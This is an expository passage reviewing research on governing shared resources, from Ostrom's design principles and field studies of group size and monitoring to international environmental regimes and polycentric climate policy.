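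A longer historical record also casts doubt on the place of graduated sanctions. In a 2018 set of short essays in *Science*, opened by Boyd and Richerson's *Tragedy revisited*, the historian Tine De Moor discussed 30 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. She and her colleagues had studied the commons' rulebooks, some of them medieval, and hardly ever found penalties that rose with repeated offences among commons that survived for more than 200 years. The commons that lasted longest attached sanctions to the fewest rules. De Moor suggested that compulsory meetings had encouraged compliance instead, because members who understood why a rule existed had less reason to break it.

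Rulebooks record the penalties a commons could impose, though, and practice may have been gentler or more flexible. Castellón's ordinances alone, for example, don't show how small its fines were in practice. De Moor's finding still suggests that long-lived commons managed without a written scale of penalties, and it fits Frances Cleaver's observation that villagers in Zimbabwe spent their time reaching agreement rather than punishing anyone.

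### Group size in the field

Olson expected larger groups to do worse, but field results are mixed. *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) lists studies in which large groups did worse, studies in which they did better, studies in which the smallest and largest groups did worst, and studies in which size made no difference. Some of the confusion arises because Olson counted everyone who stood to benefit from the good, while most field researchers count the people who take part.

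Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal studied 21 villages in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya, whose inhabitants jointly guard community forests. In *Group Size and Collective Action*, they reported that medium-sized villages were much better at monitoring than small or large ones, which were both fairly poor at it. If monitoring means paying a guard, small villages may be unable to raise enough money. If a guard costs 1,000 a year and each household can spare 25, then 40 households can afford one but 20 cannot, however well they get on. Beyond 40, extra households bring in more money than the guard needs, and each household becomes easier to overlook when contributions are collected.

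Poteete and Ostrom, writing about forests in 2004, also thought the effect of group size was curved. Yang and colleagues listed them among those who had described such a curve in words. Yang and colleagues also remarked that Agrawal and Goyal's plot of collective action against size leaves out everything else that differs between villages, and they set out to measure the curve with those other factors held constant.

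The study site was the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China, home to about a tenth of the world's wild giant pandas and some 4,900 people in 1,200 households. In 2001 the reserve began paying households to guard the forest against illegal logging. It divided about 40,100 hectares among some 1,100 households, assigning each parcel to a group of one to 16 households. Households could not choose their parcel or partners, so friendly neighbours could not sort themselves into small groups, which makes this a better test than most. Each group decided how to patrol. If inspectors found illegal logging on a parcel, every household in the group lost part of its payment, unless the group had reported the culprit.

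Yang and colleagues surveyed 156 households about the time they spent on patrol, and used satellite images to measure the change in forest cover on 151 parcels between 2001 and 2007. Effort per household peaked in groups of eight or nine, at 9.2 days of labour a year. Forest cover also grew most under groups of nine, by 15.8 per cent. On their fitted curve, the gain is about 9 per cent for parcels with one household and between 10 and 11 per cent for those with 16. The result held when they left out the single-household parcels or the two largest groups.

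They explained the peak by two opposing effects of group size. On their estimates, each extra household made a given household about 15 per cent more likely to free ride. It also made the group about 10 per cent more likely to enforce its own rules strictly, and strict enforcement cut free riding by about 52 per cent. Multiplying the last two figures gives a reduction of about 5 per cent for each extra household, which offsets only a third of the increase. On these numbers, free riding always grows with the group. The estimates show that both effects exist, but they cannot show the group size at which one outweighs the other, because each effect is assumed to be equally strong at every size. The evidence for that turning point is the fitted curve.

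The reserve gave larger groups the more distant parcels and slightly higher pay, but Yang and colleagues found that neither distance nor payment produced the curve. Households with strong ties to local leaders spent 54 per cent less time on patrol, and the researchers thought these households' reputation alone kept loggers away. They warned that the best group size would differ elsewhere, since few places have a panda reserve's budget for payments and inspections.

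At about four people to a household, the best groups at Wolong had some 37 members and the largest about 65. A country of 10 million people is around 150,000 times the size of the largest, and a curve fitted to groups of 1 to 16 households can't be extrapolated that far. The finding is relevant to how big the bottom layer should be, and the best size at Wolong is not far from the groups of 50 in the six-layer arithmetic. Wolong is also a layered system, with a bureau that inspects parcels and leaves each group to deal with its own shirkers, as the Philippine federation did with its dam teams. But money from above holds Wolong's groups together, and the bureau answers to the state, not to the households.

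A much longer record comes from the Italian Alps, where communities managed forest and pasture as common property for centuries. Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* summarizes a study of several hundred of them. Between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries the region's population more than doubled, yet the average community stayed about the same size, because those that grew too large split into two or more self-governing ones. Forest and pasture communities were similar in size, so the limit seems to have come from the people rather than the land. The splitting supports Olson's claim that a small group cannot simply expand. It solves the problem of size within each community but leaves open who settles matters between communities.

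### Giving a community one principle

Yang and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their field had no randomized experiments. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) filled part of that gap with *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, which reports a large set of coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. They randomly chose 400 communities to receive help in setting up their own monitoring of a shared resource, and compared them with 347 that did not receive it. Random assignment avoids the problem of the Himalayan guards, because a village's troubles no longer affect whether it gets a monitor.

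Most of the 400 communities took up regular monitoring over the following year. Across the six countries, resource use fell, and people became better informed about the resources and more satisfied with how their community managed them. These effects were all modest.

A single principle, monitoring, can therefore help even when outsiders introduce it. But the effect in the trials was modest compared with the contrast in the case studies, where 27 of 28 commons with accountable monitors succeeded and only two of the ten without them did. The two kinds of study measure different things, and a year is a short time for a forest to change. Still, if monitors alone explained the contrast in the case studies, the trials would probably have found a larger effect. Most communities with good monitors probably had many other advantages too, as the work on combinations suggests. The trials also don't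 show whether villagers will keep patrolling after the organizers leave, which is the test Ostrom cared about.

Larger attempts to transplant such institutions have a poorer record. Ruth Meinzen-Dick, writing in the same *Science* collection as Boyd and Richerson, noted that governments and donors had spent millions of dollars on programmes to create or strengthen water users' associations, with limited success. Organizers who worked closely with farmers could make a difference, but the work was slow and hard to extend to many places.

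Her own team tried something cheaper, a game about groundwater played with farmers in India. Players chose between crops that used different amounts of water and earned different profits, then saw the effect on a simulated aquifer. Communities where farmers had played were significantly more likely than comparison communities to adopt real groundwater rules. The outsiders helped the farmers understand the problem but left the rules to them, which is closer to how the Los Angeles pumpers proceeded once they had agreed on measurements of their basins.

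### When the threat comes from outside

Trials and case counts mostly consider the risk that a commons' own members will ruin it, but many commons are instead threatened by a stronger outsider, such as a logging company, a trawler fleet or a government that wants the land for a park. In *Social movements as key actors in governing the commons*, Villamayor-Tomas and García-López (2018) analysed 81 cases from 27 countries in which communities had mobilized against such threats. They assessed whether the protest had strengthened, weakened or not affected each principle.

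| What the movement affected | Cases with information | Cases where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Clear group of users | 64 | 43 |
| Recognition by outside authorities | 54 | 32 |
| Nesting | 50 | 37 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 43 | 41 |
| Collective choice | 23 | 19 |
| Sanctions of any kind | 4 | 4 |

Rubber tappers in the Brazilian Amazon occupied forest and won reserves where only they could tap and gather. Struggles by Mexican forest communities against timber concessions led to a 1986 law recognizing their right to manage their own forests. These communities had to fight for the recognition that Ostrom's seventh principle calls for, and the principle does not cover how to win it.

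The effect on nesting is directly relevant to scale. Of the 37 cases where a movement strengthened nesting, 68 per cent involved gaining representation in government bodies and 58 per cent involved creating organizations that joined several user groups. Traditional fishers in Goa formed an association against commercial trawlers, then helped to found a national forum after seeing that fishers along the rest of India's coast faced trawlers too. In Nepal, a national federation of forest users pressed for women to hold half the seats on local forest committees, and the government added this to its guidelines in 2009. Federations also provided their members with lawyers, credit and better prices. Olson thought a central body had to provide services of this sort to keep small groups in it.

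This is some of the best evidence on how layers begin. The farmers of the Philippine federation needed each other's labour for a dam, but these groups often had no physical link, and a common opponent gave them a reason to combine. It is less clear what keeps such a federation going once the opponent has left. Several federations took on everyday work such as forest management services, which would give members a reason to stay.

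Only 12 per cent of the movements operated across a whole country or state, while 44 per cent stayed within a single community. Villamayor-Tomas and García-López also chose cases because the communities had mobilized, and scholars are more likely to write about a movement that achieved something. The figures therefore cannot show how often communities mobilize to defend threatened commons, or how the commons in these cases would have fared without mobilization.

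Some movements did harm. Leaders became answerable to political parties or foreign donors, and national organizations replaced varied local rules with standard ones. The landless workers' movement in Brazil imposed strict rules on its new settlements, and settlers lost interest in farming together because they put more into the work than they got back. The decline stopped when the movement relaxed the rules and let the settlers organize themselves.

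## The principles applied to international environmental regimes

The forest guards, irrigators and protesters in the field studies all lived under a national government, but states that share an ocean or a river have no government above them. The first case for applying Ostrom's principles to states rested on an analogy between local and global commons. McGinnis and Ostrom (1992), in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, gave three reasons to take the analogy seriously. First, many local and global problems are similar in substance. Second, their logic is similar, because each user gains by taking a little more but everyone loses when all users do. Third, a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines what people need to cooperate locally.

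*Local Commons and Global Interdependence* (Keohane and Ostrom, 1995) compares states with villagers who share a commons. States have no higher authority to enforce their treaties, and people in a remote village may get just as little help from distant officials. Since villagers have learned to monitor and punish one another without that help, states might learn to do so too.

States are tempted to cheat for the same reason as villagers who share a commons, but they lack the villagers' means of dealing with cheats. Governments find it harder to monitor one another, and Barrett's model of treaties shows how much they lose because they can't exclude outsiders.

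The third reason is that an international body could harm local systems as Nepal's government did, but from further away. This reason does not depend on the analogy and has better evidence behind it. The government built the Chiregad irrigation system, with modern engineering works, to replace five systems that farmers had made and run themselves. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) reported that Chiregad's designers did not study the farmers' rules, and that the new system had never supplied water reliably to more than two of the villages. In a comparison of 97 farmer-owned and 21 government-owned systems in Nepal, farmers at the far ends of the canals grew the equivalent of 2.37 full seasons of crops a year in the farmer-owned systems, against 1.82 in the government-owned ones.

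Cole and McGinnis write in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy* that Ostrom thought local self-government could sometimes succeed, but liked to say that there were no panaceas. Her husband Vincent had written in 1968 that national arrangements would not be enough to manage the atmosphere.

In 1999 Ostrom and colleagues listed six reasons to expect trouble with global resources, including the number of people, their cultural differences, the links between resources, and the speed of change. Another was that treaties bind only the governments that agree to them, so any government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. Los Angeles water producers had the same difficulty with the city of Hawthorne, but they had a court to settle it.

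The last reason was that there is only one globe to experiment with. Suppose ten regions each write their own fishing rules, and each has a one in five chance of making a mistake that causes its fishery to collapse. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten fisheries collapse is about one in ten million. If one body writes the rules for all ten, the chance is one in five. Separate regimes make it very unlikely that people will lose every fishery at once, though they don't make any single fishery safer. This benefit disappears when everyone depends on the same atmosphere.

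### Stern's six differences

Paul Stern of the US National Research Council had been working on large commons since the 1970s, when he ran a laboratory game about commuting. Players chose between driving alone and sharing a car while the oil ran out. He doubted that the results would hold outside the laboratory, because a few players could easily talk face to face and a nation's drivers could not. Some studies of American energy-saving programmes supported his doubt. Programmes run by community groups or town-owned utilities did better than similar ones run by larger, more distant organizations.

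Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, set out six differences between the resources Ostrom studied and global ones:

| | Local resources | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Usually tens to thousands of square kilometres | The whole world |
| Number of users | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions |
| Awareness of the damage | People use the resource on purpose, and most live from it | Damage is a side effect that those who cause it hardly notice |
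| Who bears the harm | Mostly the users | Largely other people, often abroad or not yet born |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied |
| Chance to learn | Good, because the resource recovers within a generation and behaves fairly steadily | Limited, because recovery is slow, the science is complex and there is no second planet to compare |

The analogy is weakest on the question of who bears the harm. Ostrom deliberately excluded from her 1990 study any resource whose users could seriously harm outsiders. Suppose an activity brings a group 10 units of benefit and causes 30 units of damage. If all the damage falls on the group, its members gain 20 by stopping, and good institutions help them stop. If only a fifth of the damage falls on them, they gain 10 and lose 6, so they are better off carrying on, and good institutions would help them do so more effectively.

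Stern added that users of global resources have different interests. A few large companies and government agencies do most of the extracting, while millions of households use the resource in small or indirect ways. The large users have strong reasons to keep extracting, and many are corporations that can escape much of the consequences by moving to another country or another line of business.

### What he kept and what he changed

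Stern rejected only one of the eight principles outright. He thought it made little sense to define boundaries for the users of a resource that everyone uses, although national borders can still show which government must enforce an agreement. He was less sure about matching rules to conditions. The planet has too many ecological conditions for any single set of rules, but a rule might still reflect an important fact, such as that carbon dioxide affects the climate for at least a thousand years. A limit on total emissions over 40 years therefore suits carbon dioxide better than a target for one year.

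Stern kept the principle of participation but changed who should take part. If the people who damage a resource aren't the ones who suffer from the damage, a vote among users may produce rules that protect the users. He therefore wanted meaningful participation by everyone with an interest in the resource or affected by its use.

For the same reason, Stern almost reversed the principle about monitors. Ostrom's monitors answered to the users, because cheating hurt the users. Large users of a global resource are best placed to know how much they take, but they gain by reporting less. Stern wanted monitors who were independent of these users and accountable to all the affected parties. Monitors would also have to work worldwide to detect leakage, and somebody would have to decide what to count. A country's share of fossil fuel use can vary greatly depending on whether one counts the fuel it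 burns or the fuel that others burn to make the goods it buys.

Stern thought graduated sanctions and inexpensive ways of settling disputes were probably as important for global commons as for local ones, but harder to provide. The parties to a dispute may live under different legal systems or in different centuries.

Stern's doubts about the last two principles, local rule-making and nesting, matter most for very large groups. When a village makes rules for its own forest, the effects fall mainly on the village, but a province or company may use the same freedom to shift harm onto others. Stern therefore warned that applying these principles globally could be counterproductive. Higher authorities might have to restrict local freedom in some matters but not in others.

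Small units sometimes need help as well as permission to act. Households that want to save energy, for example, often misjudge which changes would help most, and many lack the money to make them. Stern reworded Ostrom's principle so that higher authorities would supply knowledge and other resources as well as delegate power where needed.

He then added four principles of his own. The first is to fund research on the resource, because users cannot see its condition as a herder can see his pasture. The second is to combine that research with wide public deliberation, because those who profit from a resource are tempted to believe the most optimistic forecast. The third is to plan for institutions to change as knowledge does. The fourth is to use several types of institution, including some outside government. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, for instance, had studied companies that follow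 costly environmental practices to protect their reputations with customers and competitors.

Stern's list has a weaker basis than Ostrom's, because global commons offer few successes to compare, as he acknowledged.

### Five regimes from the Rhine to the ozone layer

Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) examined five cases, three of them international, in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*. They used published studies to code each case for the principles and checked disputed points with outside experts.

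The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most widely known success. Scientists discovered the danger in the 1970s, and nearly every state eventually joined the treaty. The Rhine drains land in eight countries with about 60 million people. States along the river agreed on a pollution treaty in 1963, but the river improved much more under an action plan that ran from 1986 to 2000. By the 1990s, concentrations of several pollutants had fallen to half their 1960s levels.

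The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park covers about 345,000 square kilometres off Australia. In 2004 the authorities raised the share of the park closed to fishing from 4 to 34 per cent. Numbers of the targeted fish rose, but coral kept declining because of climate change and pollution from the land.

The other two regimes did worse. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for Atlantic bluefin tuna, which sells at high prices in Japan. The western stock stayed low but stable between 1985 and 2007, while the eastern stock declined. In Indonesia, forest cover fell from nearly 85 per cent of the country in the 1960s to less than half. Deforestation dropped after Suharto's dictatorship ended in 1998 and rose again after 2005, though sources disagree about by how much.

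Fleischman and colleagues split each of three principles in two, as Cox and colleagues had done in their review. Their codings of the regimes end in 2000 for the Rhine, 2007 for tuna, and about 2012 for ozone and Indonesian forests.

| Principle | Ozone layer | Rhine | Great Barrier Reef | Indonesian forests | Bluefin tuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear group of users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested | Yes |
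| Clear limits to the resource | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive | No |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive | No | Yes, no clear effect |
| Collective choice | Yes | No | No | No, growing after 1998 | No |
| Monitoring of the resource and its users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Weak |
| Monitors accountable to users | International agencies instead | Interest groups instead | No | No, growing after 1998 | Limited |
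| Graduated sanctions | Not applied | For factories, not for farms | Yes | Weak or none | Weak or none |
| Conflict resolution | Negotiation instead | Negotiation instead | Yes | Democratic politics instead | No |
| Right to organize | No | Yes | No | Weak, improving | No |
| Nested enterprises | Yes, no clear effect | Yes | Minimal | No, growing after 1998 | Yes, no clear effect |
| **Outcome** | **Partial improvement** | **Partial improvement** | **Partial improvement** | **Continued decline** | **Continued decline** |

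Fleischman and colleagues concluded that two conditions mattered consistently, clear boundaries and monitoring of the resource itself. Their finding on boundaries seems to contradict Stern because the two works use the word differently. Stern meant a line that keeps people out, whereas Fleischman and colleagues credited the Rhine and ozone agreements with making clear who had which rights to pollute. An agreement can do that without excluding anyone from the cleaner air or water, so this sort of boundary does little about free riders outside the treaty.

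The three regimes with strong monitoring of the resource had the best outcomes, and in each of them officials used the findings to improve the rules. The link between outcomes and monitoring of people's behaviour was less clear. The reef authorities found it very hard to watch users over such a large area, yet fishing outcomes improved. On the Rhine, large firms reported their own discharges and nobody monitored the farmers, and pollution from factories fell much more than pollution from fields.

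Five cases can support only a little of this. If a feature is present in three of the five regimes and is unrelated to success, the chance that those three are exactly the successful ones is one in ten. With eleven features to check, at least one such match would not be surprising. The coders also knew which regimes had succeeded. Fleischman and colleagues called their cases "heuristic", meaning that they used them to develop hypotheses rather than as a strong test of the theory. They chose the cases partly because they already knew them and because other scholars had written enough about them.

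Their text and summary table also disagree in places. One passage lists unclear user boundaries and a lack of nesting among the features shared by the tuna and forest failures, but the table records clear users and nesting in the tuna regime. They counted graduated sanctions as a strongly supported principle, although they found no case in which graduating the penalties clearly affected the result. The findings on monitoring don't have these inconsistencies.

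### Agencies and scientists in place of users

None of the five regimes provided clear evidence for the principle that monitors should be accountable to users, which had the strongest support in the review of 77 smaller commons. The principles rank very differently at the two scales. Government agencies did most of the monitoring in the large regimes, and they were accountable to users only indirectly, if at all.

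Fleischman and colleagues suggested this was because others had taken over the users' role. On the Rhine, Dutch farmers' associations, environmental groups and waterworks associations did the monitoring along with industry. International agencies did all the monitoring under the Montreal Protocol. At the reef, the park authority, the state of Queensland and a national marine science institute shared the monitoring, and Australian voters could hold their governments responsible for it.

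Waterworks that draw from the Rhine use the river as much as the factories that discharge into it, and they suffer when it is dirty. They had the same reason to watch upstream polluters as an irrigator has to watch the neighbour who takes water before him, so "substitution" may be the wrong word for the Rhine. In this respect the Rhine fits Stern's revised principle, under which monitors answer to those affected. The ozone layer has no such neighbours, which may be why its monitoring depended so much on agencies.

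Scientists played a larger part than in the village cases. They discovered the damage to the ozone layer, raised public concern and helped governments agree on a remedy. They did much the same at the reef. On the Rhine their work mattered less, though long-term measurements gave the states a common picture of the problem. Tuna scientists had decades of research but still disputed how the stocks were related, and governments routinely ignored or manipulated their advice on catches. Fleischman and colleagues could not say why governments followed scientific advice in some cases and not in others.

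The tuna case shows the limits of better information. Measurements helped settle the groundwater disputes under Los Angeles partly because a judge was ready to impose a settlement. No one could do that to the governments in ICCAT. In 1999 Ostrom and colleagues had hoped that tracking devices, the internet and digital maps would let large groups monitor one another. These tools make cheating easier to detect, but someone still has to act on it.

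### Group size, power and dependence

All five regimes involved many more people than Ostrom's villages, but three of them still improved. Fleischman and colleagues found that groups with similar interests did better, but warned that this might depend on how they had defined the groups. Although the Rhine has 60 million inhabitants, they treated its states as the governing actors and its industries as the users. At the reef they treated commercial fishers as one group and recreational fishers as individuals. Their summary marks "small group size and homogeneity" as present in four of the five regimes, although the text describes all five as large. The successes are therefore weak evidence of how millions of individuals would behave, since most of them were not parties to the agreements.

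Indonesia shows that a small group's advantages can harm a resource. Suharto rewarded his supporters, especially army officers, with concessions for timber, mines and plantations. His regime organized the people who profited from the forest into a small group with similar interests and suppressed everyone else. People who wanted to protect the forest remained isolated from one another until recently. Olson's theory would predict both outcomes. After 1998 more people were watching the loggers, but corruption around timber also grew more complicated. Fleischman and colleagues thought these two changes might explain why deforestation first fell and then rose.

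Power was also unequal among states. Japan bought so much of the tuna catch that it nearly had a veto in ICCAT's negotiations. DuPont, a major chemical producer, played a key part in the early ozone talks. Its involvement may have helped, because industry had found substitutes for the harmful chemicals and so depended less on making them. Without a substitute, a company in DuPont's position would have had reason to block the treaty.

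In Ostrom's cases, people who depended on a resource had a reason to look after it. In four of the five large regimes, economic dependence encouraged overuse. Governments that relied on timber income cut more forest, and those with valuable tuna industries pressed for higher catches. Australian fishers cited their dependence in arguing against closing more of the reef, but the government closed more of it anyway and paid businesses more than 250 million Australian dollars in compensation. Attachment to the resource helped to protect it only on the Rhine, where it took the form of a growing appreciation of the river's ecology and culture.

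This is probably because a farmer at Törbel knew that his family would still use the alpine pasture in fifty years and that outsiders could not take what he spared. A tuna fleet has neither assurance, so the more it depends on the fish, the more it loses by limiting its catch.

Compensation also mattered in the two pollution treaties. Upstream countries can pollute a river without feeling any of the effects, so they have no reason to stop unless others compensate them. The Rhine states ended a deadlock by redistributing some of the costs and benefits between upstream and downstream users, and rich and poor countries did the same in the ozone talks. This is a different form of Ostrom's principle of proportional benefits, since all users in her villages both caused the harm and suffered it.

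### Layers without a clear effect

Results for nesting were again mixed. The Rhine regime joined national regulation to international and European rules, which seems to have helped. ICCAT also joined national regulation to an international treaty, but the eastern tuna declined. The ozone regime had layers, but the researchers did not consider them an important reason for its success. The reef improved with few layers for its size, while the land that drains into it had several layers of government and did worse.

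Indonesia came closest to showing how layered governance can fail. After 1998 the country gave district governments substantial power, and at first deforestation fell, though an economic crisis may have caused this. Districts now had authority over the forest, but most of the timber tax went to the central government. Income from farmland and oil palm was shared more evenly, so a district earned more by letting people clear the forest. This fits Stern's warning about local actors who push costs onto others. Any design based on nested groups has to settle who bears the costs and who benefits at each level, as the nine Philippine irrigation societies did when they matched water to labour.

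Knowing that a regime has layers of governance reveals little about what those layers do, as in the review of 77 smaller commons. The problem is worse at the international level, because almost every treaty sits above national governments and would count as nested.

### After the codings

The tuna regime later did much better than its coding suggests. ICCAT cut the eastern quota and tightened its controls around 2010. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, moved Atlantic bluefin from Endangered to Least Concern and credited enforced quotas. The smaller western population was still far below its 1970s level. ICCAT had the same basic structure of national governments under a treaty throughout the decline and recovery, so nesting cannot explain the change. Stricter limits and enforcement are more likely explanations.

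The ozone regime continued to work. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Monitoring also exposed a serious breach in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Government reports had missed the increase, which is consistent with Stern's case for independent monitors.

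The Great Barrier Reef suffered mass coral bleaching in 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Its managers can limit fishing but not the warming of the sea, so even a well-run park cannot solve a problem caused outside it. In Indonesia, yearly losses of primary forest peaked in 2016 and fell well below that level in later years.

### Whose self-government is a treaty?

Whether international environmental regimes count as self-government depends on who their users are. If the users are states, the ozone, Rhine and tuna regimes all qualify to some degree, because their members negotiate the rules and settle their own disputes. The regimes are then commons with between eight and about 200 users, and they extend Ostrom's evidence to a new kind of user more than to a larger group.

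If the users are people, the claim is much weaker. Hagen and Crombez (2018), in *Governance of the global commons*, pointed out that the participants in a global regime are often not the people with a direct interest in the resource. In a village, the people who want rules also make and enforce them, but a fisher who wants a healthier tuna stock has to persuade his government, which then has to persuade dozens of others. Hagen and Crombez found attempts to extend local principles to the global scale unsatisfactory and preferred a set of overlapping regimes, which together might provide the fair representation, monitoring and sanctions that a single global body could not. Other scholars had objected that such overlaps can be inefficient, opaque and undemocratic.

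Representation can also fail by favoring one group. Governments in ICCAT represented their fishing industries, and Fleischman and colleagues suggested that this may have been a major cause of the regime's failure. Fishers had little direct say, but their industries lobbied effectively for larger quotas. People who wanted the stock to recover had no comparable representation. A federation of small groups would face the same risk if only the groups that profit from a resource were well organized.

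The Rhine states reached agreements with large polluting firms but not with farmers, and farm pollution proved much harder to reduce. This suggests that leaving polluters out of agreements can hinder cleanup, but there are other possible reasons. Farmers faced no sanctions, and runoff from thousands of fields is far harder to measure than discharge from a factory pipe.

Fishers at the reef took part in consultations but did not make the rules, yet most people complied. Fleischman and colleagues thought public campaigns and broad political support across Australia might explain this. If so, people followed the rules because they accepted the government that made them, a reason that Ostrom's principle of collective choice does not cover. This can work for millions of people, but only where they already trust the state. Indonesians had no such trust in Suharto's government, and Fleischman and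 colleagues linked very heavy logging there to the exclusion of almost everyone from government decisions.

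## Climate policy as a test of polycentric governance

Trust was also central to Elinor Ostrom's argument about climate change, the largest problem to which she applied her ideas. She made the argument in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), a background paper for the World Bank, and revised it in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). By then more than 180 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, but the United States had not, and governments still disagreed about who should pay for cuts. Ostrom thought a new treaty was vital, but that households, cities, states and regions could start cutting emissions without one. Their efforts would be necessary even with a treaty, because each government that signed would have to get its own firms and citizens to change.

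### What smaller units gain by acting first

Olson's inequality implies that no city should cut emissions for the sake of the climate, because its share of the benefit is tiny. Ostrom replied that many cuts also have local benefits. Insulation lowers heating bills, and less traffic makes the air cleaner. If *L* is this local benefit, a city gains by acting alone when *L* + *F* × *V* > *C*, where *F* × *V* is its share of the worldwide benefit and *C* is the cost.

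Suppose a city can insulate its homes for $10 million. Residents save $8 million on fuel and gain $4 million from better health. The climate benefit is worth $20 million to the world, but the city's share is a thousandth of that, or $20,000. The city comes out $2.02 million ahead, almost entirely because of the local benefits.

The next project might also cost $10 million and do as much for the climate, but bring only $6 million in local benefits. The city would then lose $3.98 million and would not do it, although the world as a whole would gain $16 million. Local benefits can therefore explain why cities make cheap cuts, but not why they would make expensive ones. Stern pointed to this difficulty when he wrote that the harm from using a global commons falls largely on other people.

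A city might need encouragement to do something that already saves money because, as Ostrom argued, people often don't know about the savings or cannot raise the money up front. Berkeley, California, paid for property owners' solar panels and efficiency improvements and recovered the cost over 20 years through a special property tax. Ostrom reported that owners applied for all of the pilot's $1.5 million within ten minutes.

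Her second argument was about trust, which climate policy needs as much as the Valencian canals did. If the only climate policy is a global one, citizens have to trust strangers on the other side of the world, and those who fear being "suckers" put their effort into seeming to comply. Ostrom thought small and medium-sized units could build this trust more easily, if information and monitoring linked them together. In one of her examples, an electricity company in Sacramento sent 35,000 randomly chosen customers a statement comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. After six months they had cut their use by 2 per cent more than other customers. The effect was real but small, and a household in Sacramento learns nothing about power stations in another country from knowing that its neighbours are saving energy. Ostrom said little about how local trust would become trust between countries.

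She also argued that nobody knew which policies worked best, so it was better for many governments to try different ones and compare the results. She wanted funders to pay for evaluation as well as for the experiments, since governments can't learn from a trial without measuring its effects.

### The drawbacks she listed

Ostrom's 2010 article lists five problems that critics had raised about many actors cutting emissions at many levels.

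| Problem | How it arises | Ostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Emissions move to places with weaker rules, or restrictions in one place raise prices and encourage production elsewhere | European chemical plants moving abroad; farmers displaced by tree planting who clear forest somewhere else |
| Inconsistent policies | Rules differ so much between regions that a new clean technology has too small a market to repay its inventor | Firms developing ways to cut emissions |
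| Inadequate certification | Projects earn rewards on the word of unqualified or overworked inspectors | A study of 93 randomly chosen projects, most of them checked by consultants without the necessary knowledge |
| Gaming | Firms collect rewards without reducing emissions | Makers of refrigerants who apparently produced a waste gas in order to be paid for destroying it |
| Free riding | Some governments and firms leave the effort to others | Fast-growing emitters with no plans to cut |

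Destroying the waste gas HFC-23 would have cost about €100 million, but buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for the credits that firms earned by destroying it.

Both this example and the study of 93 projects come from the Clean Development Mechanism, which a global treaty created to let rich countries meet their Kyoto targets partly by paying for cuts in poorer ones. In the 2009 paper Ostrom used the HFC-23 case to show that large-scale policies fail too, and a year later she listed it among the problems of having many actors at many levels. Neither reading is wrong, so gaming and poor certification do little to distinguish a polycentric system from a central one. Leakage and free riding are better tests, because a treaty that covered and bound everyone would largely prevent them.

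### Did the pledges lower emissions?

Much of Ostrom's evidence was pledges. She cited 1,026 American mayors who had pledged to cut their cities' emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, and she acknowledged that analysts had questioned some cities' claims of success. She also credited the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which caps emissions from large industrial plants and lets them trade allowances, with substantial reductions, citing a 2 per cent fall in carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2005. The system only began in January 2005, so it cannot have caused much of that fall.

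A better test compares places that made a pledge with similar places that did not. Adam Millard-Ball did this for Californian cities in *Do City Climate Plans Reduce Emissions?* (2012). Cities with climate plans had more green buildings, spent more on walking and cycling, and did more to keep waste out of landfills. But he found little evidence that the plans caused these differences. Cities whose residents cared about the environment tended both to write plans and to take these measures. He concluded that the plans largely put into writing what would have happened anyway.

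This kind of selection can produce a large gap even if pledges have no effect. Suppose green-minded cities cut emissions by 12 per cent and other cities by 4 per cent, whether or not they pledge. If 80 per cent of the cities that pledge are green-minded, and 20 per cent of those that don't, the pledgers will cut emissions by an average of 10.4 per cent and the rest by 5.6 per cent, a gap of nearly five percentage points.

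Most assessments of city pledges cannot rule this out, because they compare cities with their own targets. Angel Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Performance Determinants Show European Cities Are Delivering on Climate Mitigation*, studied 1,066 members of the EU's Covenant of Mayors and found that about 60 per cent were on track for their 2020 targets. Those cities were also subject to national and European climate laws, so some of the credit belongs to higher levels of government.

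City figures are also unreliable. In *Under-reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions in U.S. Cities* (2021), Kevin Gurney and colleagues compared the inventories of 48 American cities with independent estimates of their emissions. On average, the cities under-reported by 18.3 per cent, though some over-reported. An error that large could hide the entire cut that the 1,026 mayors promised, or show a cut that never happened. Stern asked for independent monitors because of this problem with letting large users measure themselves.

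The evidence is better for regions that imposed binding limits. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, estimated that the system saved about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of total emissions. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) matched regulated plants in four countries with similar unregulated ones and estimated a reduction of about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012. The figures are compatible because the second covers only regulated plants.

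The European system includes many independent governments, but they share a body of law and a court that can enforce it against them. The system is therefore evidence for nested governance under a strong upper layer, and much weaker evidence for voluntary coordination among equals.

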